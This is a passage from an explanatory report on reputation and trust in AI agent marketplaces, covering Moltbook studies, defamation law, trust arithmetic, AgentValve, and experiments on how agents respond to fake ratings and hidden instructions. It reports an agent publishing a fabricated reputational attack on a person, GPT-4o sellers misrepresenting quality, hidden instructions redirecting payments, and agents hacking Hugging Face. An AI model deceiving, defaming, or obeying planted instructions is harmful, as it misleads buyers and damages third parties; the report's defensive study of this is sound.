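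Agents on Moltbook also rarely downvote. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) reports only 1,084 downvotes on 6.7 million comments. For posts, downvotes were about 0.6% of the number of upvotes, whereas on Reddit they typically make up 10 to 20% of all votes. One account received 5,933 upvotes and 165 downvotes, although an automated classifier labelled 99% of its output as toxic, manipulative or malicious.

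Researchers disagree about whether the agents enforce norms. Zerhoudi and colleagues found no evidence that they do. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, conclude that agents actively enforce norms, because many complained when automated token-trading posts flooded the site. The two groups disagree largely because they define enforcement differently. Feng and colleagues found 305 complaints among 886 posts that discussed the flood, but the flood was about 600,000 posts. Agents objected, but there is little sign that the spammers faced any consequences.

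None of these studies measures mockery separately. The closest category in Zerhoudi and colleagues covers irony, exaggeration and mild provocation, which made up 33% of the content they classified. Harassment, insults and other toxic language made up 3%. Ten accounts produced roughly a fifth of the content in the three harmful categories, so averages are a poor guide to how a typical agent behaves.

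Feng and colleagues found that agents usually ignored hostile comments or gave neutral replies. Still, 13.7% of the comments under hostile posts were hostile, compared with 3.6% under other posts. Hostility may spread from one agent to the next, or some topics may attract more of it.

### How much people steered Moltbook

Agents on Moltbook may also have been following human instructions. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, and that a security flaw let people post as any of them. Because OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule, Li treated regular gaps between posts as a sign of autonomy and irregular gaps as a sign of human intervention. Among agents with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and the rest fell in between.

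Zerhoudi and colleagues interpret irregular timing in the opposite way. Of the 100 most active agents they studied, 99 had irregular timing, but many acted within seconds or fractions of a second, which suggests scripts that work in bursts. Li's 54.8% may therefore include many automated accounts. That figure is also a share of accounts, so it doesn't show that humans wrote more than half of the posts.

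Even an agent that posts without supervision follows files written by people. When Moltbook limited what new agents could do on their first day, their average activity fell by 88%. Advice to upvote good posts had little effect, and making upvoting an explicit step raised the share of comments with an upvote only from 4.4% to 4.8% in the first few days. A designer who wants agents to challenge false reports should probably build that check into the system rather than rely on encouragement.

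### Attacks by agents on other agents

Agents on Moltbook insult one another. Feng and colleagues found hostile comments there, counting only those aimed at another agent. But there seems to be no well-documented case of an agent researching another agent and publishing a sustained attack on its reputation, as MJ Rathbun did to Shambaugh. The false criticism in ALIGN came from two agents that Zhu and colleagues had added as attackers.

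The lack of cases may be partly due to a lack of records. In November 2026, the researcher J. Nathan Matias was still asking online whether anyone was collecting examples of harassment by AI agents. An agent whose reputation suffers also won't reliably publicise the attack, and its operator may notice only a drop in business.

### Who may answer for an agent's false report

An AI agent is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it. Someone with a complaint has to find a person or company responsible for what it wrote. Techdirt reports that a US appeals court took a similar view of hacking law in August 2026, holding that a person, not the AI agent, does the "accessing". That ruling doesn't cover defamation, but it suggests that courts will attribute an agent's actions to the people behind it.

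In US law, defamation generally requires a false statement of fact about an identifiable person or company, made to a third party by someone who was at least negligent about whether it was true. Public figures must show that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth. "Clauses 14 and 15 were missing" is a factual claim, while "a bad translator" is probably opinion. A false report about an agent could defame its operator if readers would understand it to be about the operator.

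Fault can be hard to prove when no person read the statement before it appeared. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025 after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. The journalist had seen warnings about errors and did not believe the claim, and the court found no negligence. An agent that publishes an accusation to strangers without a warning about errors would be harder to defend in court.

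A platform's liability for what it shows may depend on who wrote it. In the US, Section 230 generally protects websites from liability for what other people post, but it is less clear that this covers a summary written by the site's own model. A Munich court temporarily barred Google from spreading false claims about two publishers in its AI-generated search summaries. Techdirt reports that the court treated the summaries as Google's own content. A marketplace that condenses thousands of reports into one paragraph could face the same argument.

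A separate US rule from the Federal Trade Commission, in effect since October 2024, covers fake reviews. It prohibits businesses from creating or selling reviews by people who don't exist or never used the product, including reviews written by AI. It also prohibits them from buying such reviews if they knew or should have known the reviews were fake, and from paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative. Knowing violations can bring penalties of more than $50,000 each. The rule defines a consumer review as the opinion of a real or supposed consumer, so it may not cover a review that one agent openly writes about another.

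Applied to the translator, these rules point to different parties:

| What an agent writes | Who may have to answer in law |
|---|---|
| Praise from invented customers, posted for the translator's operator | The operator, under the rule on fake reviews |
| A false claim that the translator leaked a contract, posted by a competitor's agent | The competitor, for defaming the translator's operator |
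| A marketplace summary that states the false claim as fact | The marketplace, at least on the Munich court's reasoning |
| An accurate complaint about two missing clauses | Nobody, because the statement is true |

In the matplotlib case, the claim that Shambaugh felt insecure reads like opinion, so the invented details would be stronger grounds for a lawsuit. The operator could say that nobody had checked the post, but letting an agent publish unchecked claims about named people might itself be negligent, especially if the post stays up after complaints. Shambaugh would first have to identify the operator, who came forward only anonymously. A marketplace can avoid this problem by verifying who runs each agent before letting it post, and keeping the name on file in case a court asks for it.

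## Deciding how far to rely on a reputation

Even with a well-kept log, the purchasing agent has to choose between paying the translator, refusing, and placing a smaller order first. The right choice depends on how likely the translator is to do the job properly and how much the agent would lose if it didn't.

### How sure an agent needs to be

Suppose the translator is slightly cheaper than a supplier the agent already knows. If the agent hires the translator, it gains $2 if the translator is honest and loses $20 if not. If p is the chance that the translator is honest, the average result is 2p − 20(1 − p) dollars, which is positive only when p is above 20/22, or about 91%. For any deal, the break-even chance of honesty is the possible loss divided by the sum of the possible gain and loss.

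If the agent can limit its loss to $5, for example by paying in instalments, the break-even level falls to 5/7, or 71%. Under the rule of succession, a translator with no complaints needs ten favorable reports to get above 91%, but only two to get above 71%.

The possibility of fake reports limits how much an agent should trust a record. Suppose there is a 10% chance an operator invented the whole record, and any operator that does so always cheats. The agent's confidence then can't exceed 90% however many favorable reports it reads, so it should never risk $20 to gain $2. With three favorable reports, its confidence is 0.9 × 80%, or 72%, which is just enough to justify risking $5 for the same gain.

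The agent can use the same arithmetic to value a safeguard. At 80% confidence, hiring the translator with $20 at risk loses $2.40 on average, so the agent should refuse. Limiting the loss to $5 turns this into an average gain of $0.60, which is the most the agent should pay for that protection. A perfect check before hiring would be worth up to $1.60, because the agent would then hire only if the translator was honest.

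A good record also justifies less trust as the order grows. If the translator's record will bring it $2,000 in future profit, it has good reason not to cheat on a $40 job, but less reason not to disappear with a $4,000 advance. Sellers who plan to leave the market have little reason to protect their records. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of eBay by Cabral and Hortaçsu, in which sellers' negative feedback rose 44% before they left.

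### Turning a record into a limit

An agent's reputation can affect the terms of a deal as well as whether it goes ahead. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes capping the value of transactions for low-trust agents and requiring oversight of their work, while letting agents with high reputations operate with minimal intervention. *AgentReputation* (2026) would keep a separate reputation for each kind of task and use it to decide what an agent may access and how closely others check its work. For example, a good record in translation would not give an agent more freedom in handling payments.

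Both proposals reduce scrutiny of an agent as its reputation improves, which is risky if the agent can then take larger orders. *MiniRep* (2026) rates agents on their conduct in the current task as well as their long-term record, to catch sudden changes. It covers groups of agents that debate a question, where there are several answers to compare. The purchasing agent could similarly order the first ten pages of the contract and check them before it pays for the rest.

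An agent's own experience should usually count for more than other agents' reports, because it knows the experience is real. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026) starts from first-hand evidence and adds testimony at a reduced weight. Suppose the translator has done two good jobs for the purchasing agent, and eight strangers then report bad ones. At full weight, these reports would lower the translator's score from 75% to 25%. At a tenth of the weight, they would lower it to 62.5%. But on an open register, 80 fake reports at a tenth of the weight would count as much as eight at full weight, so the purchasing agent should also limit the total weight of strangers' reports.

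### How AgentValve limits what a buyer can lose

No global score is a safe basis for a large payment on an open register such as ERC-8004, where a fake rating can cost less than a cent. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposes a payment system that uses no global score. Agents state how much money they would trust particular other agents with. A payment can go ahead only if one or more chains of these trust links can together cover the full amount.

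Suppose the purchasing agent trusts a proofreader with $30, and the proofreader trusts the translator with $12. The purchasing agent can then pay the translator at most $12:

1. Software outside the blockchain finds the route, and a program on the blockchain checks it.
2. The program sends the $12 to the translator and reserves $12 of trust on both links, so that no other payment can rely on it at the same time.
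3. If the purchasing agent reports good work, the program releases both links and adds a direct $12 link from the purchasing agent to the translator.
4. If it reports bad work, both links permanently lose $12. The purchasing agent then trusts the proofreader with $18, and the proofreader's link to the translator is empty.
5. If it reports nothing before a deadline, the program releases the links and adds no new trust.

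A cheat can create thousands of fake identities that trust one another with millions of dollars, but every payment from an honest agent to the group still has to cross a link that an honest agent extended to it. If there are two such links of $10 each, honest agents can have at most $20 at risk in the group at any moment. A new seller can buy its first link from a founding member for a non-refundable fee equal to the trust it receives.

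In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, the amount at risk stayed at the limit, while under two policies based on global scores it grew in proportion to the number of identities. This result illustrates the proof more than it tests the system, because Zhang and colleagues set up the other two policies to approve more money for each extra identity.

The limit caps the amount at risk at one time, not total losses over time. AgentValve doesn't refund a cheated buyer, and trust can grow quickly. After one good $12 job, the purchasing agent can pay the translator $24, half directly and half through the proofreader. After a good $24 job, it can pay $48, which is enough for the $40 translation. A patient cheat can build up trust in the same way. If a client doesn't notice missing clauses before the deadline, the trust is restored as if nothing had gone wrong, and the translator can cheat again.

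AgentValve also blocks many honest payments while the network is small. Zhang and colleagues built a network of 1,055 agents from Ethereum transactions and tried 100 payments. The links could not carry 44 of them by any route, and only 50 went through when each payment was limited to eight chains of at most ten links. In an artificial network of 8,192 better-connected agents, every payment went through. Approving a payment over a single direct link costs about $0.04 to $0.21 on Ethereum. That is reasonable for a $40 translation, but not for the one-cent payments that were typical in the data behind Anduin.

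### How agents respond to ratings and popularity claims

A break-even rule helps only if the agent follows it. In several experiments, language-model agents responded to signs of quality, but often by the wrong amount and sometimes when no evidence supported those signs.

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had shopping agents choose among eight products on a mock shopping page, and randomly varied each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and labels. Two of the researchers work at the company MyCustomAI. The table shows how often an agent would choose a product after each change if it originally chose that product 10% of the time.

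| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating rises by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Shop adds an "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Shop adds a "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

A rise of 0.1 stars is worth a lot to a seller and can be very easy to fake. If a product has 20 ratings that average 4.4, four fake five-star ratings raise the average to 4.5. Posting all four on the blockchain Base would cost about one cent. With GPT-4.1 as the buyer, the rise would double the product's sales. All three agents also preferred products in the top row of the page, which had nothing to do with quality, and telling them to ignore position did little to change this.

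Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much more a model would pay for a product described as popular. They showed a model two closely matched products, added a one-sentence popularity claim to the description of one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The table shows this price premium for headphones. Jev is a model that returns a probability for each option instead of text.

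| Model | "Over 1,000 customers" | Best-seller, "over 10,000 customers" | "#1" best-seller, "over 100,000 customers" | "Recommended by audio experts" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.3% | 12.9% | 21.4% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 13.4% | 15.1% | 14.0% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.4% | 10.4% | 14.0% | 8.4% |
| Claude Haiku | 1.0% | 9.8% | 8.7% | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.4% | 1.8% | 8.0% | 1.6% |
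| Jev | 0% | 2.0% | 15.4% | 1.5% |

If GPT-4o responded to translators the same way, one sentence about 10,000 customers would be worth about $5 on a $40 job. The experiment treated the claims as true, so giving them some weight may be sensible, but the models had no way to check them. A claim can influence a model's choice even when the premium is small. At equal prices, Claude Sonnet also tended to choose the headphones that experts recommended, but it switched once they cost slightly more.

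*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft experiment on false claims, simulated a market where customers' agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents and paid for orders. The market had no rating system, so businesses could only describe themselves. Some descriptions contained invented awards, fake reviews, claims such as "50,000+ satisfied customers", or hidden instructions to the customer's agent.

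None of these had much effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, though hidden instructions presented as an emergency sometimes worked on Gemini. Invented awards and popularity claims drew extra payments from two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B. Hidden instructions often redirected all payments from these two models and GPT-4o to the cheating business. Newer models may well resist better, but a market will usually include some cheap or old ones.

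Even the models that resisted manipulation tended to accept the first offer. Across the models, agents chose the first offer 60 to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. A reputation can't influence an agent that pays before comparing sellers, so Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses would gain more from replying faster than from improving what they sell.

An operator can reduce these problems by having ordinary software make part of the decision. The software can wait until several offers have arrived, remove unverified popularity claims, and calculate the break-even level. The language model then only has to judge what the reports describe.

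### What CoopEval found about the alternatives

Reputation is one of several ways to make cooperation in an agent's interest. In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues compared it with others in the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma, in which each player gains by slightly undercutting the other. They prompted every agent to maximise its own points. The table shows the average scores, again from 0 for universal defection to 1 for universal cooperation, and the results of a simulation in which models that scored well became more common over 1,000 steps.

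| Mechanism | How it works | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Agents play once | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | The same agents keep playing and see the last three rounds | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation | Partners change every round, and agents see a partner's last three rounds | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Reputation with more history | Agents also see how the partner's earlier partners behaved | 0.23 | not calculated |
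| Mediator | Agents may let a neutral program choose for them | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | Agents agree on payments that depend on what each one does | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Before using a mediator or a contract, the agents proposed designs for it and voted on them. The prisoner's dilemma shows why a good design works. Two cooperators get 2 points each, and two defectors get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

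Suppose a contract makes each defector give the other player 2 points. If the other player cooperates, defecting yields 3 − 2 = 1 point, while cooperating yields 2. If the other player defects, defecting yields 1 point because the two transfers cancel out, while cooperating yields 0 + 2 = 2. Cooperating is therefore better by 1 point whatever the other player does.

A mediator can achieve much the same without payments. It cooperates for both players if both delegate their choice to it, and defects for a player that delegates alone. If its partner has delegated, a player gets a payoff of 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by choosing for itself.

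Neither mechanism requires an agent to predict what strangers will do later, which may explain why both scored much higher than reputation. Agents expressed uncertainty about the other players' intentions or strategies in 58% of the reasoning they gave under reputation. Tewolde and colleagues prove that contracts, mediators, repetition and the reputation system with more history can all support full cooperation in theory, so the low scores for reputation reflect how these models used it.

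The results behind the averages were uneven. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56 and was sometimes too generous. With a mediator, GPT-4o scored 0.24 because it often failed to delegate. An operator whose agent negotiates contracts should check both whether the two sides cooperate and how they divide the gains.

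### Deposits and independent checks

CoopEval's contracts had a great advantage over real ones because the program had an exact record of each player's actions. In a translation market, someone has to check whether a translation is missing clauses before payment can depend on the result.

Lei and colleagues tested a system that lets the buyer decide how far to rely on a seller's reputation. Sellers and buyers both ran on GPT-4o, and only the seller knew a product's quality before the sale. With ratings alone, sellers misrepresented quality. In another version, a seller could back its claim with a deposit, and a buyer could pay a fixed fee to challenge the claim and collect the deposit if it was false. Deposits reduced deception, even when sellers received messages that put them under financial pressure.

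The deposit has to be large enough to allow for faults that nobody notices. Suppose a translator saves $4 by skipping the thorough check, clauses are then missing 40% of the time, and the client notices and wins a challenge in half of those cases. The translator has a 20% chance of losing its deposit, so the check is worthwhile only if the deposit is above $20. If the client can't read the translation and never notices missing clauses, no deposit is large enough.

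Random inspections can fill that gap. If an inspector finds every missing clause and the translator then has to refund its $40 fee, the marketplace has to inspect at least 25% of jobs, because 25% × 40% × $40 is $4. At $8 per inspection, that adds an average of $2 per job. Reputation alone is cheaper, but its deterrent effect also depends on clients noticing faults. The two work well together because verified inspection results are much better log entries than opinions.

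### Name registries, credit records and liability

Deposits, inspections and reputations are all less effective if an agent can abandon its name. Several proposals would tie agents more firmly to their operators, though some of the people proposing them have a stake in the outcome.

In *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, Sine (2026) argues for the Agent Name Service, an open standard modelled on the system that gives websites their names. It would let an agent verify who operates another agent, whether that agent's software matches the registered version, and whether its ownership or software has changed. Sine is chief strategy and legal officer of GoDaddy, which contributed to the standard. GoDaddy sells domain names, so it could benefit if agents need similar names.

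The service would address a weakness of reputation logs. In Sine's example, a supplier buys the agent that a company uses to choose suppliers, keeps its name and software, and nudges it to recommend the supplier's own products. With notice of the new owner, readers would know that the old record may no longer apply. But a verified name shows only who is responsible for an agent, so a translator with a verified name can still leave out two clauses.

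US senator Mark Warner wants the government to keep a register of trusted AI agents, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. He also wants agents to act like fiduciaries, who must put their clients' interests first. A government register would go further than a name service, because somebody would have to decide which agents deserve trust and when to remove one.

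A known operator can also be liable for what its agent does. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, points out that California could sue OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the state knew whose agents they were. A bill from senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make companies liable when their agents hack into other people's systems. But it is often less clear who is responsible. Mike Masnick of Techdirt, writing about the appeals court's ruling on hacking law, says the challenging part is working out which person did the "accessing". Lawsuits are also too slow and expensive for a dispute over a $40 translation.

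Lopez worries mainly about an agent with no owner, which could copy itself to a rented server and control its own money. Lopez knows of no documented case but sees no technical obstacle. Lopez therefore calls for a credit system for AI agents. Lopez founded the AI Rights Institute, which develops legal and economic frameworks for AI accountability, so the proposal would advance the institute's own work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* describes a more general credit record, a portfolio of signed credentials that other agents issue for particular kinds of work.

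An ownerless agent that can copy itself could use one copy to earn a good record and another to cheat under a new name. A credit system would therefore also need an entry cost, or clients that are wary of newcomers.

### A test to run before launch

A marketplace can find many of these problems before real money is at stake. The test needs a simulated market in which clients and translators run on the same models, prompts and log as the real one. Most of the translators should be honest. The designer then adds four that follow fixed instructions:

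- A persistent defector takes the payment and always delivers incomplete work.
- A falsely accused cooperator always does good work, but early in the run a client posts a detailed false complaint about it.
- Two colluders deliver bad work, praise each other and post false complaints about everyone else. In some runs they have one account each, and in others they have ten each and replace any that get a bad record.

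Unlike the attackers in ALIGN, these colluders can open new accounts. The designer should also run the market without a log to see how often clients still avoid bad translators. The limits below use the earlier figures, in which a careful check costs $4, the next job earns $12, and 2% of reports are false, but the results are made up.

| Added agent | What to measure | Stop the launch if | Example result |
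|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent defector | How much less often clients hire it than honest translators, after five complaints | The gap is below 33 points | 80% against 35%, a gap of 45 points: pass |
| Falsely accused cooperator | Number of jobs before clients hire it as often as other honest translators | It needs more than five jobs | 30 jobs: stop |
| Two colluders | How often clients hire them with two accounts and with twenty | Extra accounts bring them more work | 40% with two accounts, 75% with twenty: stop |

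The limit for the defector is the point at which careful work starts to pay, because 33% of $12 is about $4. The limit for the falsely accused agent depends on the error rate. If 2% of reports are false and recovery takes five jobs, an honest translator spends about 10% of its time under a false complaint. If recovery takes 30 jobs, that share rises to about 45%, and the translator's record becomes a poor guide to its work.

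The accused agent's recovery should also depend on how it behaves. The designer can repeat the test with an agent that starts to deliver bad work after the complaint. If clients rehire it as soon as one that keeps doing good work, good conduct brings no advantage after an accusation, and the designer should stop the launch even if recovery is fast. Letting the agent reply or appeal in some runs would show whether those procedures help.

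Another reason to stop would be if clients lost more money with the log and the colluders than with no log. The log would then be making the market worse, even if the colluders earned less than honest translators.

The designer should look at each run separately, because an average can hide a few in which cooperation collapsed. If cooperation collapses in none of 20 runs, the true rate of collapse could still be as high as 14%. With no collapses in 100 runs, the rate is probably below 3%.

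In the example, the market identifies real cheats but fails the other two tests. A shorter memory for unverified complaints might speed up recovery, and a limit on each operator's influence might stop the colluders, but either change could also weaken the market's response to the defector, so the designer has to repeat all the tests after any change, including a change of model. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official version, Allouah and colleagues found that the agent went from preferring the bottom row of the page to preferring the top, and that sales shifted substantially between products that had not changed.
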